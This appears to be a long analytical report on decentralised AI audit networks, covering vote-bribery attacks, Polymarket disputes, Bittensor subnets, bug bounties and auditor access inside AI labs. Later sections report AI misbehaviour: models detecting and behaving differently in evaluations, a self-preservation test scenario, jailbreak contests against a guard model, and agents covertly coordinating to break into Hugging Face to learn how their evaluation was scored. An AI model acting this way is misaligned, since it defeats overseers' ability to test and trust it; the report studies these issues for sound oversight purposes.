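Attackers may not need a majority, since a group with just over 34% of the panel's stake can make any sound step fail. If the network treats that failure as the consensus, it pays the group and penalises everyone who voted correctly. Honest auditors may then leave, which increases the group's share. *Discouragement Attacks* (2018), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, analyses a similar strategy against participants who run the computers that maintain a blockchain. The attackers accept losses themselves to reduce other participants' income and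 drive them out, sometimes in preparation for a takeover.

An auditor could also work honestly all year and sell a single vote. She would give up 3.0 units and lose another 4.0 on average, so she would profit from any bribe above 7 units. If TRUST's reward of 6 units were worth $10, a $12 bribe would be enough. A good reputation would lower her chance of being slashed, so she could accept an even smaller bribe.

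Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may choose when to attack. They rely on reputation, sealed votes and the random selection of auditors to limit the damage. Random selection makes it harder for a vendor to know in advance which auditors to bribe.

### Bribes that may cost nothing

A vendor can avoid this difficulty by publicly offering a bribe to whoever joins the panel. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes an offer, which he credits to Andrew Miller, that could succeed without the briber paying anything.

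Suppose an auditor earns $6 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise, and the panel is about to fail the hiring model. The vendor promises $6.01 to every auditor who votes to pass it, but only if the majority fails it. An auditor then faces these payments:

| | Vote to fail | Vote to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Majority fails the model | $6 | $6.01 |
| Majority passes the model | $0 | $6 |

With the vendor's promise, an auditor earns more by voting to pass, however the others vote. If all the auditors do so, the model passes and the vendor owes them nothing. Slashing raises the amount the vendor must promise but does not remove the incentive. In TRUST, the vendor would have to promise more than 10 units, to cover the lost reward of 6 and the average penalty of 4.

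A promised bribe works only if the auditors believe the vendor will pay, so the vendor can put the money in a smart contract that pays automatically. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study such bribery contracts for the computers that maintain a cryptocurrency. Commit-reveal voting does not prevent this, because the votes eventually become public and the contract can read them. In an ordinary secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so a briber does not know whom to pay.

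Buterin considers several defences against bribery. Voters could put down large deposits and lose them if they end up in a narrow minority, so the briber would have to show that it could cover those losses. A later round of voting could decide whom to reward for an earlier one, but corrupting one later round would affect the rounds before it. Voters could also agree that 51% will tell the truth while 49% vote for the bribe and collect it. But each voter would gain by joining the 49%, so the plan would fail.

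He still thinks such votes may work in practice, because enough people may be honest. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* also argues that even the basic scheme may have some resistance to bribery. Whoever would lose from the false verdict could offer a counter-bribe. In a betting market, traders on the other side may have millions of dollars at stake. But women whom a hiring model would reject next year don't yet know they will be affected, so they are unlikely to outbid the vendor.

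Spreading votes among more people can make bribery cheaper. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) shows that small participants in Bitcoin bear little of the cost of an attack they join. Suppose a corrupt verdict would cut the value of a network's tokens by $20 million. An auditor with 0.01% of the tokens would lose $2,000, but her vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. She would probably lose the same amount if she refused a bribe, so she might accept $50.

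### Disputed votes on Polymarket

Polymarket, a large prediction market, offers extensive evidence of how token voting works when money depends on the result. It settles many of its bets through an outside system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, which was $750 in a case CoinDesk (2025) reported. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period. A challenge can lead to a vote by holders of UMA's token. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the vote uses commit-reveal, takes two to four days, and ends with UMA slashing those who voted incorrectly.

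Few proposed answers are disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) likewise found disputes in less than 1% of the markets settled through UMA. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 votes and found that 54% ended in the verdict "too early", which usually means only that someone proposed an answer prematurely. The system therefore appears to work well most of the time for simple public facts.

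Its best-known failure came in March 2025, in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The market settled as "yes" although there was no deal. CoinDesk reported that the market's estimated probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. A trader who bought $10,000 of "yes" shares at 9 cents each would have received about $111,000. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one holder cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about 25% of the votes.

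A quarter of the votes is not enough to win, so other holders must also have voted "yes". Some may have followed the largest voter. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) notes that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early. Voters may also sway one another in discussion. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders settling outcomes by arguing in an online chatroom.

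In other large disputes, people agreed on the main facts but not on what the question meant. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) and Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, report three examples:

| Question | Size of market | Point in dispute |
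|---|---|---|
| Would Polymarket launch in the US by the end of 2025? | $59 million | Whether opening to a small group of testers counted |
| Would the company Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026? | $60 million | Whether a sale in May counted if the company disclosed it on 1 June |
| Would the US and Iran make peace? | $345 million | Whether an interim agreement was a "permanent" end to hostilities |

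Liu and colleagues concede that slashing is "not well-defined" when a question has no single correct answer, and they leave such cases outside their security guarantee. Safety audits involve many questions of this kind, such as whether a gap in shortlist rates is acceptable.

Whoever writes or clarifies a question may therefore have more influence than the voters. Nechepurenko found that the creators of Polymarket questions issued 1,549 clarifications, mostly after the question had gone to UMA but before anyone had proposed an answer. In the Strategy dispute, Polymarket could not override the vote, but it told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count. Liu and colleagues cite a July 2026 news report about traders suing Polymarket over the eventual "no". An audit network that writes its own definition of fairness would have similar influence over its auditors.

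### Who holds the votes

Voting power in UMA is concentrated. In 2025, according to *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65%, which was enough to pass a decision. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that nine wallets cast roughly half of the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. Wallet counts are an imperfect measure of concentration, because one person can own several wallets and one wallet can hold tokens for many people.

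A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised in Chepkova's *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026), linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. A conventional court would not let a judge bet on the case, though these stakes do not prove that the voters were dishonest.

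Outlook Money reports that token votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume in April 2026, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. Kalshi, a rival exchange, settles disputes itself, under rules it files with a US federal regulator. Its customers have to trust one company, but they know who is responsible for each decision.

An audit network with tradable tokens could have similar conflicts. The hiring vendor, its investors or a competitor could buy tokens and vote on the audit without having to bribe anyone. If the network were anonymous, nobody else might know who they were.

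### Token prices, appeals, identity checks and forks

Defenders of token voting argue that corrupting a vote would destroy the value of the attacker's own tokens. UMA's designers intend buying enough tokens to control a vote to cost more than any profit from corrupting it. That comparison has to include every decision the attacker could corrupt, and Liu and colleagues object that the fall in the token's price bears no fixed relation to the gain from any one decision. The attacker also needs a share only of the tokens that people vote with, not of all tokens in existence. In the Ukraine case, people voted with about 20 million tokens, if 5 million were a quarter of the votes.

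The deterrent is even weaker for safety judgements. Everyone could check whether Ukraine had signed a deal, so a false answer embarrassed UMA within days. If an audit network wrongly approves the hiring model, the evidence may take years to emerge, or may stay confidential, so the attacker would have plenty of time to sell the tokens.

Appeals are a better remedy for obvious errors. Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service on Ethereum, selects jurors at random, with a greater chance of selection for those with more stake, and moves money from jurors who vote with the minority to those who vote with the majority. The losing party can pay to appeal to a jury about twice the size, for example going from three jurors to seven and then 15. If each juror independently has a 70% chance of being right, the chance of a correct majority rises from 78% to 87% and then 95%.

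But if only 40% of jurors would recognise a subtle form of discrimination, the chance of a correct majority falls from 35% with three jurors to 29% with seven and 21% with 15. An appeal on a safety question should therefore go to better-qualified auditors, who may not be the ones with the most stake. Liu and colleagues' trusted reviewer could fill this role, but the network's verdicts would then ultimately depend on whoever appoints the reviewer. Appeals also cost money, which gives the vendor an advantage over the applicants.

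Identity checks would let a network verify that an auditor has relevant qualifications and exclude anyone who works for the vendor or owns its shares. TRUST already requires human experts to prove their credentials, and Nechepurenko notes that a newer version of UMA's contracts can restrict who may propose answers. Identity checks cannot stop a qualified auditor from secretly taking a bribe, but they make it possible to bar her for life or take her to court. However, whoever controls admission can also keep people out, as with a permissioned blockchain.

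Caps on stake work only with identity checks, because otherwise someone with 40% of the tokens can divide them among eight wallets and stay within a 5% cap. Caps also conflict with the deterrence condition, because they limit how much an auditor can lose. If the cap is $100,000, four bribed auditors can lose at most $400,000 between them. At a 10% chance of detection, that deters only bribes totalling less than about $44,000.

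If attackers capture the vote, honest users can, as a last resort, fork the network by copying its records and starting a new version in which the attackers' tokens are worthless. This answers a problem that Buterin (2015) raised in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*: an attack costs nothing if the attacker is powerful enough to succeed. With a credible threat to fork, even an attacker who wins the vote could lose the value of their tokens.

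The threat works only if users agree on which version is honest. They could agree if attackers falsified a public election result, but it would be much harder if auditors disagreed about a hiring model and the records they relied on were confidential. Both versions might survive, one with a pass and the other with a fail, and the vendor would advertise the pass.

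## What decentralised audit networks have delivered so far

Two networks, Trishool and Aurelius, already pay strangers in tokens to test how AI models behave. Both run on Bittensor, a blockchain project that rewards many kinds of AI work, so they use its scoring system and share its weaknesses.

### How Bittensor scores and pays

Bittensor is divided into subnets, each a marketplace for one task. Participants called miners do the task, and validators score their work. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), the blockchain gave 41% of each subnet's new tokens to miners, 41% to validators and the people who staked tokens behind them, and 18% to the subnet's creator.

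To score a miner, the blockchain finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded, and cuts higher scores down to it. Suppose three validators hold 20%, 35% and 45% of the stake and give a miner 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first two hold 55% of the stake and both gave at least 0.6, so the 0.9 becomes 0.6. The miner's total, weighted by stake, is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.465, and its pay depends on how this compares with other miners' totals.

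The rule stops a small validator from inflating a friend's score, but it can also leave a discovery unrewarded. Suppose only the first validator recognises that a miner's prompt exposes a subtle bias. She gives the prompt 0.9, the other two give it 0, and the blockchain cuts her score to 0. The miner earns nothing for the prompt, and the validator gains nothing from recognising its value, because validators earn the most by backing miners whom the rest of the subnet also rewards.

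Validators can also earn rewards by copying. If scores are public, a validator who repeats the last round's consensus will usually be close to the next one without testing anything. Bittensor's developers responded by letting subnets seal scores temporarily, which helps only if miners' rankings change while the scores are sealed. Lui and Sun suggest discouraging copying by basing more of a validator's pay on agreement with the consensus, but this could instead reward copiers, whose scores are usually close to the consensus already.

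Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, analysed 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority. These figures include miners, many of whom hold little stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held about two-thirds of the stake in the median subnet. Small and new subnets tended to be the most concentrated, which suggests that a new audit network could be too.

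Stake also predicted rewards much better than performance did. The correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95 for validators and 0.50 to 0.80 for miners. The correlation between a miner's "trust" score and its reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. Trust measures how far validators agree about a miner, so even this weak correlation does not show that Bittensor rewards good work.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Like other caps on stake, though, it works only with identity checks. Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after their data ends, so stake may be more or less concentrated now.

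### Trishool

Trishool belongs to Astroware, a company based in Delaware. In Trishool's first phase, miners wrote test scenarios for Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model acts out a scenario with the model under test, and another judges the transcript. Petri also has users outside Bittensor. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute built evaluations with a pre-release version.

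According to Trishool's code repository, validators ran each miner's prompt on five models, one of which was misaligned. The prompt scored 1 if it identified the misaligned model and 0 otherwise. This design is sensible because the organiser knows which model is misaligned, so nobody has to vote on what counts as bad behaviour. But a single success is weak evidence that a prompt works. If a useless prompt amounts to a random guess, it succeeds one time in five, and a miner who submits one every day has an 89% chance of at least one success within ten days.

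Trishool is also less decentralised than it looks. Validators run the tests, but they send the results to a platform run by the operator, Astroware. That platform supplies the weights that determine miners' pay, which the validators then post on the blockchain. Astroware could therefore change who gets paid without bribing or outvoting anyone. The setup instructions also include a program that automatically installs each new version of the subnet's code on a validator's computer.

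The first phase lasted ten weeks and drew 392 contributors, including medical, legal and financial specialists, according to Astroware's *6,000 Hours of Red-Teaming* (2026). Reviewers cut about 40% of the candidate scenarios, leaving 200. If the title's figure of 6,000 hours is right, that works out to about 15 hours per contributor and 30 per finished scenario.

Many of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one detail, which makes the results more informative than a plain pass or fail. In one pair, a widow confides in a companion AI. In the first version, the AI will be shut down if she agrees to see a therapist, and in the second, it keeps running whatever she decides. If a model discourages therapy only in the first version, concern for its own survival is a likely reason.

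However, the scenarios are only test questions, and Astroware's article names no tested model and reports no results. Astroware published the scenarios as an open dataset and offered them to the Petri project, which had not accepted them as of March 2026. Anthropic's own team added 70 scenarios in *Petri 2.0* (2026). The crowd produced more, but these counts don't measure quality. A fair comparison would run both sets on the same models and count the failures that only one set exposes.

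In Trishool's second phase, miners try to get past Astroware's safety filter, called a guard model. Trishool's *Challenge Number #0004*, from April 2026, set them against an AI agent built on Qwen3 32B, an open model, while the guard checked the agent's inputs and outputs. Each week, miners attack for four days, and Astroware spends three days retraining the guard on the attacks that worked.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin, 2026) explains how the contest scores attacks. For attempts to extract secrets, the organisers plant passwords and other private data in the agent's environment, and a program checks whether the response contains them. AI judges score attempts to elicit harmful text. The researchers chose exact matching for secrets because an invented password that looks real can fool an AI judge.

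This is useful product testing, but it is not an independent audit, because the same company makes the guard, sets the rules and runs the platform. On public benchmarks, the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The company's researchers then reviewed 1,420 errors against its own rules and decided that the benchmarks were wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. This lowered the miss rate to 3.1%. Some of the corrections look right, such as treating "Tell me a joke about men" as harmless, but somebody outside the company should have made these decisions.

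It is unclear how much the miners have improved the guard. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, the first guard trained on their attacks, raised the average F1 score on seven benchmarks from 0.858 to 0.865. On Aegis, the benchmark with the largest gain, it missed 37% of harmful prompts instead of 43%. Astroware also trained it on synthetic data, so the miners' attacks may explain only part of these gains. A better measure would be how often new attacks succeed against each version of the guard, but in July 2026 Sangameswaran and colleagues still listed publishing those success rates as future work.

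The guard has at least two named users. TAO Daily's *Chutes Adopts Trishool’s Halo Guard in a Major Bittensor Product Deployment* reports that Chutes, another Bittensor subnet, uses it in its chat products. TAO Daily's *Trishool (SN23) Partners with Velantris, Secures First Proof Point for Halo* describes a partnership with Velantris. Both companies use the guard as a filter, and neither report describes anyone relying on the network's assessment of a model.

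The contest still seems to be running. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, November 2026) describes the weekly cycle in the present tense and extends it to a second guard that reads a model's answers, although it does not name Bittensor.

### Aurelius

Aurelius set out to find failures in AI models and turn them into a public dataset. Its *Protocol Architecture* describes the process. A miner writes a prompt that provokes, for example, a biased or deceptive answer from a target model. The miner runs the model locally, scores the answer with automated tools such as a toxicity classifier, and submits everything with a hash. Validators rerun the prompt on the same model, check the scores and judge whether the failure is meaningful. A body called the Tribunate writes the rubric, approves the tools, adjusts the rewards and curates the dataset.

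Rerunning the prompt guards against miners making up answers. But it limits the network to models that miners and validators can run themselves, which excludes most of the leading commercial ones. *Protocol Architecture* does not name the target model.

The Tribunate also has a lot of power in a network designed to avoid central authority. If its rubric rewards validators only for finding toxic language, they have no reason to look for other problems, and a hiring model that rejects qualified women in polite language would pass the audit.

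Aurelius presented its first white paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A commenter doubted that the human judges could keep giving the answers they intended if some participants were AI systems much more capable than them. These systems could manipulate the judges and drain their stake. The project would then have replaced the problem of aligning AI with that of aligning Aurelius. Aurelius replied that miners compete against the models they test, not against validators, who reward whatever the protocol defines as valuable. It also asked the forum how to define "valuable". This doesn't answer the objection, since a miner gets paid for convincing validators, whether or not the failure it reports is real.

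Aurelius has since changed direction, and in a newer white paper it proposes generating training data from simulated worlds where AI agents face the consequences of how they treat each other. It claims that models trained on this data could, in principle, stay aligned however capable they became, but it also asks readers how to check whether the data works. Generating training data is a different task from auditing, even if the data works.

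Aurelius specified what each record in its original dataset would contain, including the prompt, the response, the validators' scores and a hash. It does not appear to have released the dataset, so it's hard to say what the miners found or whether anyone used it. The project is still active, and Macrocosmos' *Aurelius Steering Competition* describes a joint contest to find directions in a model's internal activity that steer its output towards a chosen concept.

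No outside evaluation of Trishool or Aurelius appears to have been published. Nearly everything known about their results comes from the operators or from TAO Daily, a trade site that covers Bittensor.

### Audit contests and bug bounties for code

Crowds have a longer record of finding bugs in smart contracts. Bittensor also has a subnet for this, Bitsec, which uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in code, but the best-known services are ordinary companies. Code4rena and Sherlock run contests in which anyone can examine a client's code for a fixed period and compete for a prize pool. Immunefi hosts bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay people who find flaws in software already in use.

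Contests receive duplicate reports because many people find the same easy bugs. Under one version of Code4rena's rules, each of the *n* people who reported a serious bug received 10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ / *n* shares of the prize pool. A lone finder got 10 shares, while five finders got about 1.3 each. A lone finder who submitted the same bug from two accounts would have received nine shares in total instead of ten.

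Code4rena pays the most to the person who notices a bug that everyone else missed. In Bittensor or TRUST, which pay auditors to agree, that person may lose money. Code4rena can reward lone finders because they can prove they are right, often with a short program that carries out the attack on a copy of the contract. Human judges still decide how serious a bug is and which reports are duplicates.

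Duplicate reports also indicate how many bugs are left. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they saw exactly once and the number they saw exactly twice, and the same formula works for bugs. If a contest finds ten bugs that only one person reported and five that exactly two people reported, at least 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 more probably remain. The true number is higher if contestants share blind spots. An AI audit network could publish the same estimate with its findings.

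In 2022 a researcher received a $10 million bounty through Immunefi for reporting a flaw in Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. By 2024 Immunefi's total payouts had passed $100 million.

But crowds also miss serious bugs. In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, a lending service that several firms had audited. One function let users give away their collateral but didn't check that they could still cover their debts. Sherlock had reviewed that function and missed the flaw. The code then stayed in use for about eight months, with a $1 million bounty on offer, before the attacker exploited it. The attacker later returned most of the money. Sherlock, which also insured Euler, accepted a claim for $4.5 million, or about 2% of what was taken.

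Open submission also attracts worthless reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after a flood of reports written by AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% to below 5%. An AI audit network that paid for suspected failures would probably attract the same flood, and each report could take longer to check than a report about code.

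### Auditchain and financial reports

Auditchain applied a similar idea to company accounts. Its software, Pacioli, checks machine-readable financial statements against accounting rules, and the network pays participants in a token called AUDT.

Such checks are subject to the oracle problem. Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020, reported €1.9 billion in bank balances that probably never existed. Financial statements with such a false balance can still satisfy every arithmetic rule, such as that assets equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity.

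### Which AI failures a crowd can demonstrate

Some failures of AI systems are almost as easy to demonstrate as a bug in code, but others depend on judgement:

| Failure | What a finder can show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reveals a secret | The answer contains a password that the organisers planted | How likely this is in normal use |
| An agent takes a forbidden action | A log from a test environment records the action | Whether its instructions clearly forbade it |
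| A hiring model scores the same application lower under a woman's name | Both scores, from repeated runs | Whether the average gap is large enough to matter |
| A companion AI manipulates its user | The conversation | Whether the advice was manipulative |

An open contest with automatic payment suits the planted password best and the companion AI worst, because a full transcript may not settle the argument about the companion AI. In another of Astroware's scenarios, a hospital's AI discovers that the chief executive approved unsafe surgical gauze, and it can email an inspector and a journalist. Some auditors would fail a model that contacted the journalist without permission, and others would fail one that stayed silent. Someone has to decide which behaviour is wrong before a contest can pay for failures in this scenario.

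Even when failures can be demonstrated, a contest needs careful rules if the model's output varies between runs of the same input. Suppose changing the name on an application shifts the hiring model's score by more than ten points 1% of the time, just by chance. A contestant who tries 1,000 applications will find about ten such cases and could submit them all as discrimination. The organisers should rerun each case several times and pay only for gaps that persist.

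Contestants also need access to the system they are testing. Smart contract code is usually public, so anyone can copy it and attack the copy, but the hiring vendor would have to give strangers at least query access to its model and keep the version fixed during the contest.

If nobody claims the prize, the vendor can't advertise the model as fair, because the contestants may have lacked skill or time, or the prize may have been too small to attract them. An employer would still need an auditor to measure the shortlist rates, and a standing bounty could then catch individual failures that don't show up in the averages.

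## What auditors need to see inside an AI company

Bounty hunters can test a hiring model through the same interface its customers use. They may find that it scores an application lower under a woman's name, but not why it does so or whether the vendor already knew. Auditors need evidence from inside the company to answer those questions. AI companies have begun to share such evidence, but only with a few organisations whose staff they can identify.

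### Levels of access

Auditors can have four broad kinds of access, and each could reveal something different about the hiring model:

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | The model's answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Identical applications from men and women get different scores |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity | The model infers an applicant's sex from the name of her school |
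| Training records | The data, earlier versions and the vendor's own tests | The model learned from recruiters who marked down career breaks |
| Staff and internal logs | Interviews, messages and records of real use | An engineer reported the gap months before the vendor released the model |

Auditors with deeper access still need to query the finished model, because only its answers show whether there is a gap in scores. Training records can explain such a gap.

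In 2024 most outside audits of leading models relied on queries alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries were not enough. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of having to guess them. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it no longer displays. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the company's documents, code, data and test results, to help them decide what to test.

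*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) was more cautious. It treated queries as the minimum for an informative audit and asked when auditors need more access. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any type of model and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. The paper also held that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the vendor gives the auditor a different model, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

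When the product is an agent, auditors may need more than full access to the model. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, warns that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the software's effect. Similarly, the hiring vendor's software might discard some applications before the model scores them.

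Auditors' access limits how much assurance an audit can provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level one covers time-limited audits of particular systems, and level four would require continuous checks. They recommend level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements than at level one.

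### Models that recognise tests

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to deceive someone.

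Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found in joint work with OpenAI that models' awareness of being evaluated affects what they do (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). However, a model that suspects a test may still behave as usual.

An audit could greatly underestimate misbehaviour if the model can detect tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary cases but never when it detects a test, and it detects 96% of tests. In 1,000 tests it would misbehave about twice, instead of 50 times. Running more tests would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. Networks such as Trishool, whose contestants invent scenarios, have this problem however many people take part.

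Deeper access offers two partial remedies. An auditor with the model's weights can look for internal activity linked to the model suspecting a test, suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, although the suppression may affect other behaviour too. Auditors can also use internal logs to study what the model did in ordinary use.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons for auditors to look inside the company. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Querying the released model would not reveal a gap in that monitoring.

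### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The nonprofit evaluator METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answer keys.

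Hugging Face could identify an intrusion from its own logs, but finding out what the agents had told each other beforehand required records from OpenAI. The agents' reasoning also gave METR evidence of their motive, which affects the remedy. Locking away the answer keys might stop agents trying to copy answers, but it would do less to stop agents trying to learn how the grader works. The motive is less certain than the number of agents involved, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the actual cause of its behaviour.

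Apollo Research notes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

METR's staff saw far more than the public did, but they tried to let readers judge the evidence for themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that a careful reader should be able to interpret the report about as well as she can. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing evidence also lets outside scientists evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She thinks most companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so for now investigators should concentrate on producing evidence.

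### METR's access at Anthropic

METR's access to AI companies grew quickly during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team.

EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and have similar access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

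METR had already started a large assessment at Anthropic in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for just over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

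METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can follow benchmark scores, but without internal records they have little basis for separating the effect of AI from that of more staff or computing power.

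The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

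In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But they thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

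Members of the British parliament have to trust it too. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information could accelerate other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

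### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will work inside the company, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, whether models do so while OpenAI uses them internally, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The agreement allows Apollo Research to explain publicly what limited its work.

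Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to review selected alignment evaluations, a large number of transcripts, and a handful of models with their raw reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it must approve each embedded staff member.

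At least one of the models is for OpenAI's internal use only. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about such models, so Transluce could not tell the public about a problem in one of them. This is one of the situations that worry Apollo Research most. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme breaks Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

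### TRUST's answer: give each auditor a piece

It would be much harder for an open network to get this kind of access, because each additional person who holds a secret makes a leak more likely. Suppose each auditor who holds a file has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it or losing it to hackers. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is then about 6% with six auditors and over 99% with 500.

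Attackers already target professional evaluators. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses.

In TRUST, Huang and colleagues try to limit the damage from a leak by encrypting each segment of a reasoning trace separately. Each auditor can read only the segments assigned to them, so one careless auditor can leak only a few fragments.

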